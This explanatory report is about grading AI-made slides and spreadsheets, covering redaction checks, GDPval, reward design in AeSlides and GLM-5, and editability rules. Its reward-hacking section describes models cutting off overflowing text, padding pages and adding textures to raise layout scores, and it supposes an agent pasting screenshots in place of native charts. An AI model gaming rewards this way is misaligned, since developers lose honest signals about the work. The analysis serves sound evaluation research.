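Checking only for text that overlaps a rectangle would also flag a black heading on a pale grey panel. Rendering the page shows that the heading is visible, so x-ray ignores it. For each bad redaction, x-ray reports the page, the position of the box and the words underneath.

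Free Law Project has run x-ray on millions of PDFs, according to its *X-Ray Bad Redaction Detector* page, and *What is X-Ray and what are "bad redactions"?* reports that redaction failures turn up almost every day. The organisation promised a "blockbuster report" in a 2021 update, but in December 2025 x-ray's creator wrote on Hacker News that nobody had yet analysed the results. The best published figure for this kind of check is therefore the 710 documents that Bland and colleagues found when they searched an archive run by Free Law Project, using their own program, which makes a similar comparison.

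x-ray only looks for rectangles. It therefore misses white text on a white page, names in the metadata and words on a hidden layer with no box over them. Its creator confirmed that it doesn't check what the width of a gap might reveal.

The colour test can also miss bad redactions. Agencies often print a white code on a black box to give the legal reason for a redaction. The box then contains two colours, so by the published rules x-ray would accept it as properly redacted even if the name were still underneath.

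The x-ray tool can also raise a false alarm about the safest method. If an author replaces "Jane Alder" with "XXXX XXXXX" in the original document and then draws a black box over the Xs, x-ray finds letters under a box of one colour and reports a bad redaction. Bland and colleagues found similar cases with their own program, where the word under the box was "REDACTED". A person can quickly dismiss x-ray's false alarms because it reports the hidden text.

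Checking for text under redactions can't find sensitive information that nobody redacted. To find that, a checker needs a list of what should be secret. In 2018, the US Postal Service released a former employee's unredacted security clearance application, including her health information and Social Security number, according to Columbia Journalism Review.

### When the file should contain less

A failed redaction scores higher than a correct one on most of the measures used for slides and spreadsheets. It has more live text, a program can extract the whole document, and a user can remove the box and keep editing. Structural quality therefore has to mean that a file's contents suit its purpose, not just that the file is easy to edit. Here the purpose is to keep a name from the people who receive the file.

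A slide can have the same problem. Suppose the workbook behind the sales chart also lists each customer's discount. A colleague who updates the chart every quarter needs that workbook, but a competitor who receives the deck shouldn't get it. The author could keep the native version for the colleague and send out a copy with a picture of the chart. The copy would score lower in an object audit because it has no data sheet, even though the author removed the sheet on purpose.

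The author should still check what the picture contains. Bland and colleagues cite earlier research showing that cropped JPEG images can retain the parts that were cropped out. A grader could test for leaks by planting known secrets, such as an invented customer name, in the original and then searching for them in the finished file, including its metadata, embedded workbooks and earlier versions. The grader should also check that everything meant to stay is still there, because an agent could pass the search by deleting the whole document.

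## Agents that check and are rewarded on the rendered page

Agents adapt to the checks they face, which for slides mostly use the rendered page. Telling an agent to look at its own pages helps it repair visible faults. Rewarding slide models for appearance during training has made their slides look better, but some models also learned to hide text that didn't fit or to fill empty areas with texture. In theory, a reward based only on appearance could also teach a model to replace native objects with a picture.

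### What GDPval's graders compared

OpenAI released GDPval, a benchmark of office work, in September 2025. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and a typical task takes an expert about seven hours. The finished work can be a slide deck, spreadsheet, PDF, video or engineering drawing.

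For 220 of the tasks, experts from the same occupation ranked unlabelled work by people and by AI models. They also had the original request and its reference files, and each comparison took over an hour on average. The work wasn't always anonymous, since Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the models, with 47.6% of its work rated as good as the human expert's or better.

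The researchers removed model names from the filenames, so graders evidently got the files themselves. A grader could have clicked on a total to see whether it was a formula, but it isn't clear how often anyone did. In a later version of the paper, Patwardhan and colleagues sort the graders' written reasons into seven kinds of failure, including factual errors, missing content, unusable files and broken formatting. None of the seven is about results typed in where a formula belongs or about uneditable charts. Graders may not have looked for these faults, or the model that sorted their comments may have counted them under another heading.

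The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 won 48% of comparisons on PowerPoint files and 45% on Excel files, well above its rate for plain text. The Decoder suggests that neat layouts swayed the graders. That may be so, but Patwardhan and colleagues point out that the plain-text tasks also come from different occupations.

GDPval's tasks end when the agent hands in its work. No one asks the agent to add new sales figures a month later, so a badly built workbook loses only if a grader inspects it and cares about how it was built.

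### Telling an agent to look at its own files

GPT-5 often lost because of obvious formatting errors, so Patwardhan and colleagues gave it a longer prompt with five compulsory checks:

1. Convert every page or slide to an image with LibreOffice.
2. Look at each image for text or graphics that are cut off, overlapping, distorted or hard to read.
3. For highly visual files, run a program that searches for blank pages, cut-off content and overlaps.
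4. Compare the work with the instructions.
5. Open each file to confirm that it isn't corrupted.

If a check found a formatting problem, the agent had to fix it and go through all five again.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that inspected their work as images | 15% | 97% |
| PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors | 86% | 64% |
| PDFs with stray black squares | Over half | None |

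GPT-5's win rate against the human experts also rose by five percentage points.

Patwardhan and colleagues attribute part of this improvement to the inspections. But the prompt also banned emojis and an unusual type of hyphen, and recommended fonts that most computers have. Programs often draw a box when a font lacks a character, so these rules could have removed the black squares even without the inspections. The researchers also let the agent fetch web pages, and had GPT-5 choose the best of four attempts. Measuring the effect of the inspections would require a prompt that added only the first two checks.

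Nearly all the agents looked at images of their work, but almost two-thirds of the PowerPoint files still had serious errors. GPT-5 must often have missed faults visible in the images, or failed to repair them. The model dates from 2025, and newer ones probably do better.

If the sales slide's title ran over the table, a visual check would let the agent see the overlap and move the title. But neither the images nor the check for corrupted files would reveal that a chart was made of rectangles or had lost its workbook. The prompt discourages building complicated visuals from layered shapes, but only because they "often appear unprofessional".

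The checks could even make a file worse. Suppose two labels overlap when LibreOffice draws a native chart. An agent could fix the chart's settings or replace the chart with a tidy picture. Either would pass, and the picture may take less effort. This is a guess, not a result from GDPval.

### Later graders and rubrics

OpenAI also built an automated grader that compares two pieces of work. It agrees with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agree with each other 71% of the time. Its software includes openpyxl, python-pptx and python-docx, which can read formulas, native charts and heading styles. The grader could therefore run an object audit if something prompted it to.

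That could be the rubric. According to the later version of the paper, the grader gets one for each task, written by one expert and reviewed by another. Patwardhan and colleagues don't describe any rule that a rubric must cover formulas or editability, so the expert seems to decide, and an accountant might well include them. A sample task in the documentation of EvalScope, a toolkit for testing models, gives five points for "Overall formatting and style of the deliverable", which a grader could judge from a picture.

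The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs its own version of GDPval, with a panel of AI models as judges. The prompt for its newer test, AA-Briefcase, comes closer to asking for good structure. It includes the instruction "Assume your files will be opened and edited by others after submission", according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

The judges may not be able to tell whether an agent followed this advice. For the pass-or-fail criteria, a judge gets the submitted file as blocks of text and images, with notes for any content that the software couldn't convert. The judge can spot a total typed in as a number only if the text includes the spreadsheet's formulas, and it's unclear from the published prompt whether it does. In a separate comparison of presentation, judges choose the work that looks more professional.

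### How a score changes a model

*Reinforcement learning* uses scores to change the model itself, whereas a check in a prompt affects only one piece of work. The model makes several slides for the same request, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the choices behind the higher-scoring slides more likely.

A common method, called GRPO, compares each slide with the others in its group. If slide *i* gets a reward of *r*ᵢ, its *advantage* is

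*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training makes the model more likely to repeat a slide with a positive advantage and less likely to repeat one with a negative advantage. If every slide in the group gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from that group.

### AeSlides and its four layout rewards

*AeSlides* (Pan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied a version of this method to GLM-4.7-Flash, a Zhipu AI model that writes slides in HTML. For each of 5,704 partly finished decks, the model wrote the next slide eight times. A program opened each slide in a browser and calculated four rewards for it, each between 0 and 1.

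| Reward | What the program measures |
|---|---|
| Shape | How close the page's width and height are to the standard 16:9 ratio |
| Whitespace | How much of the rendered image has almost no variation in brightness |
| Collisions | Elements that overlap, stick out of their containers or run off the slide |
| Balance | How far the visual centre of the content is from the centre of the slide |

The most common fault was a slide with too much content, which made the page too tall. The shape reward therefore penalises tall pages more heavily than wide ones. If *u* is the natural logarithm of the page's ratio divided by 16/9, the reward is

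exp(−16*u*² − 64 × max(−*u* − 0.04, 0)²).

A page 1,280 pixels wide and 720 pixels tall scores 1. The score falls to 0.64 at a height of 800 pixels and to less than 0.001 at 1,000 pixels.

The whitespace reward uses the picture, while the rewards for collisions and balance use the coordinates of elements on the live page. But those coordinates don't show whether someone could edit the slide, because a table cell and a loose text box can have the same position and size.

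| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Pages within 5% of 16:9 | 36% | 85% |
| Whitespace (lower is better) | 0.059 | 0.033 |
| Collisions (lower is better) | 0.126 | 0.072 |
| Imbalance (lower is better) | 1.545 | 1.111 |
| Average human rating of layout | 3.31 | 3.56 |

The human ratings matter most, because they suggest that the model hadn't just learned to satisfy the program. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 3.44, although its difference from the trained model was significant in only one of two tests.

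Pan and colleagues chose these four faults after six annotators had labelled 2,068 records for 21 kinds of flaw. Layout flaws most influenced which slide the annotators preferred. The 21 kinds include weak contrast, badly cropped images and misaligned tables, but none covers whether the slide can be edited later.

### AI models as judges of layout

Measuring the page worked better than asking an AI model to look at it. GPT-5.2 accepted nearly every slide as 16:9, including some that were almost square, and its overall scores correlated at only 0.22 with the human ratings.

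Pan and colleagues also used GPT-5-mini's scores of the rendered slides as the reward. In about 30% of groups, all eight slides got the same score, so the model couldn't learn from them. With the four measured rewards, this happened in only 0.14% of groups.

They also report signs that the model had learned to please GPT-5-mini instead of making better slides. The evidence for this is weak:

| Reward used in training | GPT-5-mini's score (of 5) | Human rating |
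|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini's own scores | 4.754 | 3.354 |
| Four measured rewards, basic version | 4.729 | 3.435 |
| Four measured rewards, final version | 4.771 | 3.561 |

People preferred the basic version to the model trained on GPT-5-mini's scores. GPT-5-mini rated the two in the opposite order, but only 0.025 points apart, and it rated the final version higher than both.

Reviewing slides after generation didn't help either. Pan and colleagues paired the untrained model with DeepPresenter, which has a vision model look at each slide and request changes. The average human rating fell from 3.31 to 3.11. The vision model accepted the slide after one round in about 70% of cases, often despite obvious faults. It was a small model, so a stronger one might have helped, as inspection seems to have helped GPT-5 in GDPval.

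### GLM-5's three levels of reward

Zhipu AI used similar rewards for its much larger model GLM-5. *GLM-5* (2026), the model's technical report, divides them into three levels:

| Level | What the rewards read | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The HTML code | Position, spacing, colour and typography; made-up or duplicate images |
| 2 | Measurements of the page in a browser | Width, height and the boxes around elements |
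| 3 | The rendered image | Unusual areas of whitespace |

The first level checks the code, so it could reward good structure, such as a real HTML table instead of a grid of loose boxes. The technical report mentions "structural clarity" as a goal, but the properties it lists are nearly all about style, apart from a requirement that software can parse the code.

The share of pages that were exactly 16:9 rose from 40% to 92%. Human evaluators preferred GLM-5's slides to GLM-4.5's in 67.5% of comparisons overall, and in 65% when they judged looks alone. Zhipu AI presents this as evidence for the rewards. But GLM-5 is a newer model, and its slide training had other stages, such as retraining on its own best decks, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the rewards contributed.

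### Shortcuts the models found

Both projects observed *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its score without doing what the developers wanted.

| Shortcut | Where | How the developers responded |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off content that made the page too tall | AeSlides and GLM-5 | Changed how the program renders and measures pages |
| Setting a minimum page height instead of adjusting the content | AeSlides | Removed the setting before measuring |
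| Adding textures or background images so that empty areas didn't count as whitespace | AeSlides | Removed background images and blurred the page slightly before measuring |
| Manipulating the spacing excessively | GLM-5 | Changed how the program renders and measures pages |

Suppose a slide's content is 900 pixels tall. The model can add the instruction "overflow: hidden", which makes the browser cut off everything below a set height. If that height is 720 pixels, the page gets a shape reward of 1, although the audience can't see the bottom fifth of the content. Pan and colleagues remove the instruction before measuring, so the page measures 900 pixels tall and gets about 0.05. The hidden text is still in the HTML, so a check that only extracted text would find nothing wrong.

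Pan and colleagues fixed the measurements instead of adding penalties because, in their experience, penalties made the model quickly abandon any design that risked errors.

Something similar happened when the researchers removed the part of the training that keeps the model close to its original behaviour. This version had the highest total reward, 3.89 out of 4 compared with 3.35 for the normal version, and 95% of its pages had the right shape. But the researchers didn't want it, because it relied on a few cautious templates and had stopped producing most of its other designs.

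They consider these shortcuts easier to fix than those a model might find with an AI judge, because a developer can see which measurement went wrong. That seems right, but it depends on somebody noticing the shortcut, and a structural one wouldn't show up on the page the way cut-off text and strange textures do.

### When a picture earns as much as a native slide

Suppose an agent in training has to rebuild the sales slide from an image, and its reward depends only on how closely the new slide matches the image. In four of its eight attempts, it pastes the image onto a blank slide. In the other four, it builds a title, a table and a chart with a data sheet. If all eight match perfectly, each earns a reward of 1 and has an advantage of zero, so training favours neither method.

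Suppose the developers also deduct 0.01 for every 1,000 tokens (the word fragments models write in) to discourage waste. Pasting the image takes 200 tokens, and building the native slide takes 2,200.

| Method | Visual match | Deduction | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | 1 | 0.002 | 0.998 | +1 |
| Native objects | 1 | 0.022 | 0.978 | −1 |

The rewards differ by 0.02, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which is 0.01 here, so training pushes the agent firmly towards the picture. Errors could have the same effect even without the deduction, because a label on a native slide can wrap badly, while a pasted image always matches. A bonus of 0.05 for a chart with a working data sheet would make training favour the chart instead.

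The published AeSlides rewards have the same gap. A single 1,280 by 720 pixel image of a well-filled slide would have the right shape, little whitespace, no overlapping elements and a visual centre in the middle of the page, so by the published definitions it could earn close to the maximum of 4. The program removes background images before it measures whitespace, but this image would be an ordinary one, not a background.

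Neither project reports that a model learned to do this. That is only weak evidence that other agents wouldn't, because the AeSlides model wrote each slide's HTML in one pass and had no finished picture of the slide to insert. An agent that can run code can take a screenshot and paste it into a file with a few commands.

*ReFigBench* applied its cap on picture slides only twice, but it asked ready-made models for editable components and didn't train them on a score. The commercial generators that build charts from shapes don't settle the question either, since their developers could have chosen that method for other reasons.

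AeSlides and GLM-5 also score HTML pages, not PowerPoint files. If a converter later turns a table into loose text boxes or a chart into an image, the model's reward doesn't change.

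## When editability counts as part of the work, and how to grade it

A bonus for native charts only makes sense if somebody is going to edit them. A sales chart in a quarterly deck changes four times a year, but a chart on a poster won't change once it is printed. A grader needs to know who will use the file next, and how, before deciding how much a structural defect matters.

### Four kinds of next user

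| Next user | What they do with the file | What they need from it |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague | Changes figures, wording or style | Native charts and tables, inherited styles, working formulas |
| An auditor | Traces a figure to its source and tries other inputs | Formulas, links between sheets, labelled inputs |
| A program or screen reader | Extracts the content or reads it aloud | Real text, tags, reading order, stored results |
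| An audience | Looks at it | A picture that displays correctly |

These needs can differ even within one workbook. Nous Research's *Excel Author*, a set of instructions for AI agents, includes a step that recalculates the workbook before delivery so that scripts can read the stored results. A colleague who opens the file in Excel doesn't need this step, because Excel recalculates the workbook on opening.

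A colleague's tools also affect what they can change. *The slide who loved me* (Warnock, 2026) describes a 50-slide deck that the consulting firm Riplo made for a private-equity client. When the client asked Riplo to recalculate some numbers, the changes took 25 minutes, according to Riplo's chief executive. But Riplo makes its content with its own software, so the changes may have been quick because of the software rather than how the deck is built. A client who has only the .pptx file might need much longer.

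The next user can also be another agent. In Anthropic's *Understand and extend an inherited spreadsheet*, Claude takes over a revenue model from Marcus. His legend uses blue for typed inputs, black for formulas and green for formulas that use other tabs. Claude reads the legend and extends the model in the same style. If Marcus had pasted in his results instead of leaving the formulas, Claude would have had no logic to extend.

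### Regulators that require working formulas

The clearest demand for structure comes from regulators who review utility prices. In the United States, an interstate gas pipeline that wants to change its rates must support the change with cost statements filed with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). FERC's Order 884 (Federal Register, 2022) requires pipelines to file these statements and their workpapers in native format, such as Excel, with all links and formulas.

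Since 1995, FERC had required formulas only in the statements on cost allocation and rate design and in part of one on taxes. For most of the others, it stated only a preference for native files in its filing guide. In June 2021, three trade associations petitioned FERC to require every statement with "all cells, links and formulas intact", according to Pipeline & Gas Journal's *FERC Rate Change Posting Proposal Controversial* (2022).

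FERC's main reason amounts to a change test. If a link between two statements is missing, a new input in one doesn't reach the other, so a customer can't find out what the rate would be under different assumptions without first rebuilding the pipeline's model. The typed and half-linked workbooks described earlier would fail for the same reason.

State regulators make similar demands. The Washington Utilities and Transportation Commission's *File Formats* page requires native .xlsx files for any spreadsheet that displays the results of formulas. The commission's staff tested free programs, including LibreOffice, so that companies without Excel can comply. The New Hampshire Department of Energy (2023) reports that a May 2023 order required the utility Liberty to file its rate schedules in "live Excel format" with all supporting workpapers. In a Florida case about retired power plants, the regulator's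 staff asked Florida Power & Light for "the original Excel file with formulas intact".

These documents are strong evidence about auditors but weaker evidence about ordinary buyers, because a regulator has to test prices that customers can't easily refuse to pay. They also cover only spreadsheets. For slides, evidence of demand comes from sources such as the Gamma customers who wanted native charts, and from the instructions AI companies write for their own agents.

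### What the pipeline companies objected to

The pipeline company Energy Transfer argued that FERC was making it create links it had never needed, for the benefit of the few parties who wanted to dispute its rates in detail. It said those parties should pay for their own analysis. FERC answered that a pipeline has to prove its rates are justified. It added that the pipeline can recover the cost of doing so through those rates.

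Another company, BHE GT&S, asked FERC to confirm that pipelines wouldn't have to add links that had never existed. FERC refused. Energy Transfer pointed out that nobody had shown pipelines were cutting links before filing. FERC called this irrelevant, since the reader has the same problem whether someone removed the links or never made them. The same reasoning applies to an agent that does its calculations in Python and pastes the answers into a spreadsheet. It has destroyed no formulas, but an auditor still can't follow the calculation.

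FERC estimated that complying with the rule would take about 100 hours and cost $10,300 per rate case. The estimate doesn't include the time other parties save. If five of them would each have spent more than 20 hours rebuilding the model, the rule saves time overall. That seems likely for a large rate case, but 100 hours would be far too much for a spreadsheet that one person reads once.

The order, as the Federal Register sets it out, has sensible limits:

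- Two of the statements, O and P, contain no links, so pipelines can file them in any format that FERC accepts.
- Customers and other parties don't have to follow the rule, because they don't have to prove that the new rates are justified.
- A pipeline can ask FERC to keep a file confidential. A trade association had warned that outsiders might alter a live model and misrepresent its results. If a pipeline makes such a request, it should file a complete private version and a redacted public one.

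### What counts as usable in a lawsuit

US courts require less. Each side in a lawsuit can demand documents from the other. If a request doesn't specify a file format, Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, as given in e-Discovery Team's *Rule 34*, lets the other side hand over electronic files either as it ordinarily keeps them or in a "reasonably usable" form.

Cullen and Dykman's *What is a reasonably useable form of ESI under FRCP 34(b)(E)(ii)* quotes a 2006 official note that limits this choice. A party can't convert its files into a form that makes them harder for the other side to use efficiently. If it keeps them in a searchable form, it shouldn't make them unsearchable or much harder to search.

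So a searchable PDF of a letter would probably be fine, but a scan of the same letter would not. A PDF of a workbook is a harder case, because the numbers remain searchable while the formulas disappear. Losing the formulas may not matter if the dispute is about whether a payment appears in the accounts, but it makes the other side's work much harder if the dispute is about how someone calculated the payment.

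A party that doesn't specify a format may have to accept the one it receives, because nobody has to produce the same information in more than one form. Many states have similar rules, and Indiana's follows the federal wording, according to JD Supra.

FERC accepts files with less structure when its readers don't need more. In October 2025, it invited comments on a proposed rule about industry standards and asked for native files or PDFs printed from them, "but not in scanned or picture format". Readers need to search and quote the comments, and a printed PDF allows both.

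### The instructions that AI companies give their agents

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish skills for making office files. According to a description of Anthropic's collection, its document skills power Claude's own document features. They are therefore better evidence than a sales page of what the company considers good work, though agents don't always follow them.

Anthropic is strictest about spreadsheets. Its *XLSX* has the rule "Use formulas, never hardcoded results" and requires the sheet to recalculate when its inputs change. Each assumption gets its own labelled cell, so a growth formula should be =B5*(1+$B$6), with the rate in B6, never =B5*1.05.

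According to the skill, an agent can also easily ruin someone else's workbook by opening it with openpyxl in the mode that reads only stored results and then saving it. This permanently replaces every formula with a fixed value.

Anthropic and OpenAI both prefer native objects in slides but allow exceptions. Anthropic permits pictures for chart types that PowerPoint doesn't have, such as Sankey diagrams, which show flows as bands of different widths. OpenAI's *Slides* calls for native elements "when practical". Simple charts should be native so that reviewers can edit them later, but more complicated ones can be vector images. OpenAI also has the agent deliver the JavaScript program that built the deck. A programmer could edit it and regenerate the deck, but this doesn't help a sales manager who only has PowerPoint.

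Anthropic's finance skill *pptx-author* takes the opposite view on charts and recommends a picture of the chart from the financial model "when fidelity matters". Nous Research's adaptation, *Pptx Author*, explains that native charts are fragile and often don't match a firm's conventions. Both versions require a footnote that gives the sheet and cell for any number from the model, so an auditor can trace the number, but a colleague can't update the chart on the slide. A picture is a reasonable choice for a finished valuation, but a poor one for a draft that will change several times before the meeting.

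Anthropic's *pitch-deck*, another finance skill, requires real table objects and bans text that imitates columns with tabs or vertical bars. But its checklist has the agent check for this in images of the slides, where ragged columns would show but neatly aligned text boxes would look like a real table. The skill also refers the agent to a guide on verifying tables in the XML, which shows whether a table is a real object.

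The companies advertise editability to customers too. Anthropic's *Use Claude for PowerPoint* promises charts and diagrams that users can edit directly, "not static images". OpenAI's *ChatGPT for PowerPoint* promises to preserve "editable slide structure", although it warns that some advanced chart and shape editing may be limited. These promises don't prove that the products deliver editable work, but they suggest that customers probably want it.

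### When a flat file is good enough

Some work won't be edited after it's delivered. If a museum asks for a poster about whales, the printer needs the right size, sharp images and correct colours. A grader who deducts points because the whale chart has no data sheet is penalising the designer for leaving out something nobody asked for. Requiring editability can even make the poster worse, if the designer gives up a hand-drawn chart for one that PowerPoint can edit.

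The usual reply is that nobody can be sure a file is final, because the museum might reprint the poster next year with new figures. That is true, but it doesn't justify any amount of extra work. Let *c* be the extra time needed to build a chart natively, *s* the time this saves at each revision, and *n* the expected number of revisions. The native chart is worth building if

*n* × *s* > *c*.

Suppose building a native chart that matches the design takes 15 minutes longer than pasting in a picture of the chart, but makes each revision an hour faster. For a deck revised four times a year, the extra 15 minutes saves four hours a year. For a poster with a 5% chance of being revised once, the expected saving is three minutes, so the designer should use the picture.

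AI agents lower *c* by making native charts easier to build, and they lower *s* because they can sometimes rebuild a flat chart later. A chart with printed values may soon be so easy to rebuild that it hardly matters if it was delivered as a picture. But no agent can recover customer-level data from a chart that shows only regional totals, or a formula from a single number. The case for structure is therefore much stronger when flattening the file loses information than when it only adds a few clicks of work.

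A requirement to keep everything editable would also penalise a properly redacted file.

### When the brief is silent

People often ask for a file type without saying whether they plan to edit the file. "Make me a PowerPoint deck" could mean that the person wants to revise the slides, or only that the computer in the meeting room runs PowerPoint.

The file type is still a clue, because anyone who wanted only a picture could have asked for a PDF. This clue is strongest for spreadsheets. Someone who asks for a budget in Excel almost certainly wants the total to change when they change a cost. But the file type alone isn't enough, since a spreadsheet can also be a list of addresses, with nothing to calculate. Washington's rule handles this well by applying only to spreadsheets that show the results of formulas.

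People who ask for a Word file also usually expect to edit it, or at least its text. This is less certain for slides, where the purpose of the deck matters more than the file extension. A quarterly report will probably need new numbers, while a wedding slideshow won't. A request for a PDF suggests that the layout is final, although a public body may still need headings and tags in it.

Rule 34 is only a partial guide because it covers records that already exist, and an agent's new deck has no form in which anyone ordinarily keeps it. But the principle in the 2006 note carries over, so an agent that has already made a native chart shouldn't replace it with a picture without a reason.

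An agent should by default use native objects where they take little extra work, because someone who wanted only a picture loses nothing. If the brief didn't mention editability, a grader can fairly make a modest deduction for a flat chart, but a score of zero punishes the agent for guessing wrong about something the requester could have specified. Energy Transfer made a similar complaint about Order 884, arguing that FERC hadn't written the new filing requirements into its regulations. FERC replied that its proposal had described them fully. Agents should get at least that much notice before a grader fails them for breaking a rule.

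### Two decks under three scoring rules

Deck A scores 90 for looks and 10 for editability. Deck B is plainer but better built, with 70 for looks and 80 for editability. If editability has weight *w* and looks have the rest, their totals are

A: 90 × (1 − *w*) + 10*w* = 90 − 80*w*

B: 70 × (1 − *w*) + 80*w* = 70 + 10*w*

The totals are equal when 90*w* = 20, so A wins if editability counts for less than 22.2% of the score. In general, the break-even weight is the difference in looks divided by the sum of the differences in looks and editability, here 20 / (20 + 70).

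| Rule | Deck A | Deck B |
|---|---|---|
| Editability counts for 10% | 82 | 71 |
| Editability counts for 20% | 74 | 72 |
| Editability counts for 25% | 70 | 72.5 |
| 20%, with a cap of 50 on flattened decks | 50 | 72 |
| 20%, with a gate against flattened decks | 0 | 72 |

Raising the weight on editability from 20% to 25% changes the winner, so a grader who picks a round number without thinking about the next user is choosing the winner by accident.

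**A weighted sum** of scores for appearance and editability is fair when better looks can make up for harder editing. For example, a conference speaker who might reuse a few slides may well prefer the better-looking deck, even if it means an extra hour of work next year.

A cap is fair when a flattened deck does part of the job but fails at another important part. Deck A could be excellent for tomorrow's meeting but useless for the next quarterly update. The cap should reflect how much the first part is worth without the second, so 40 or 60 could be as reasonable as 50. In training, a cap can hide real differences between decks. A flattened deck that scores 70 for looks and 10 for editability would total 58 with editability weighted at 20%, and the cap would cut it to 50, the same score as deck A, which looks much better.

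A gate suits a file that is useless, or one that looks harmless but isn't. A rate filing without formulas breaks an explicit rule, and a redacted contract that still contains the names does damage however good it looks. A gate also needs a reliable test. If an audit wrongly marks 5% of decks like B as flattened, a gate lowers the average score of such decks by 3.6 points, while a cap lowers it by 1.1. Under the gate, the whole loss falls on the few well-built decks that were wrongly marked, which get zero.

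When people only want to compare products, evaluators can report the two scores separately and let each buyer decide how to weight them. Training usually needs a single number for each attempt, so developers have to choose the weights themselves.

### Writing a grading scheme

An accountant or a nurse may know nothing about the XML inside an office file, but they know what usually happens to a file after delivery. That knowledge is the most important input to a grading scheme, especially in a benchmark such as GDPval, where nobody reuses the finished files.

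1. **Name the next user.** Write one sentence, such as "My deputy updates this deck every month in PowerPoint." If the honest answer is that people will only look at the file, skip to step 4 and leave out any check that serves only an editor.
2. **Choose two or three likely edits.** Give the exact change and the expected result. Choose edits that someone in the job really makes, and that the brief either mentions or makes obvious.
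3. **Run the edits as change tests.** Use a copy of the file and the application that the next user has. Record whether each edit works and how much repair it needs.
4. **Audit the objects.** Look for faults that the edits didn't reach, such as missing alternative text or private data in an embedded workbook.
5. **Judge the rendering and compare the content with its source.** Change tests don't catch wrong starting numbers, and Anthropic warns its agents that a spreadsheet can recalculate without errors and still have wrong formulas.

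It helps to judge the rendering last, so that a handsome page doesn't influence the other judgments. The expert then decides which failures lose points, which cap the score and which result in a zero, and makes sure the brief fairly warns the agent about the serious ones.

### A hospital staffing deck

Suppose a head nurse gives an agent a spreadsheet of vacancies on eight wards and asks for a six-slide PowerPoint deck. She explains in the brief that her deputy will update the deck every month and that it will go to all ward managers. The spreadsheet also lists the nurses who have resigned, and she tells the agent to keep their names out of the deck. The slides need a column chart of vacancies, a table of wards and a diagram of what to do when a shift is short of staff.

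The next user is the deputy, who has PowerPoint and no programming skills. The head nurse chooses three edits:

| Edit | Expected result | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Change Ward 4 from 6 vacancies to 9 in the chart's data sheet | The column grows by half and its label changes to 9 | 10 |
| Add a ninth ward to the table | One new row appears and the rows below it move down | 10 |
| Move the "Call agency" box in the diagram | Its arrows stay attached | 10 |

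The audit checks that the slides have title placeholders, the chart has alternative text, and each connector is attached at both ends. It also searches the whole file, including any workbook behind the chart, for the nurses' names, because an agent that copied the entire spreadsheet into the deck would have copied the names too. Finally, the head nurse opens the deck on a hospital computer and compares its figures with the spreadsheet.

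Accuracy is worth 40 points, appearance and accessibility together are worth 30, and the edits are worth 30. A deck that contains a nurse's name gets zero. If the deputy can't update the vacancy chart, the total can't exceed 50. The brief states both rules.

One agent delivers a beautiful deck with an editable table and diagram, but its chart is a picture. Another delivers a plain deck with a native chart and table, but the arrows in its diagram detach when the shapes are moved.

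| Deck | Accuracy | Appearance and accessibility | Edits | Sum | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture chart | 40 | 29 | 20 | 89 | 50 |
| Loose arrows | 40 | 18 | 20 | 78 | 78 |

Each deck fails one edit, so the sum counts those failures equally, but they aren't equal for the deputy. If redrawing the chart takes 40 minutes, monthly updates will take eight hours a year. Attaching the loose arrows might take ten minutes, once. The cap accounts for this difference, although the head nurse could instead have given the chart edit more of the 30 points.

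If she needed the deck for a single talk, the scheme would leave out both the edits and the cap. The deck with the picture chart would then get 69 of the remaining 70 points and the other deck 58, so the ranking would reverse. The rule about names would stay if she planned to send the file to her audience afterwards.
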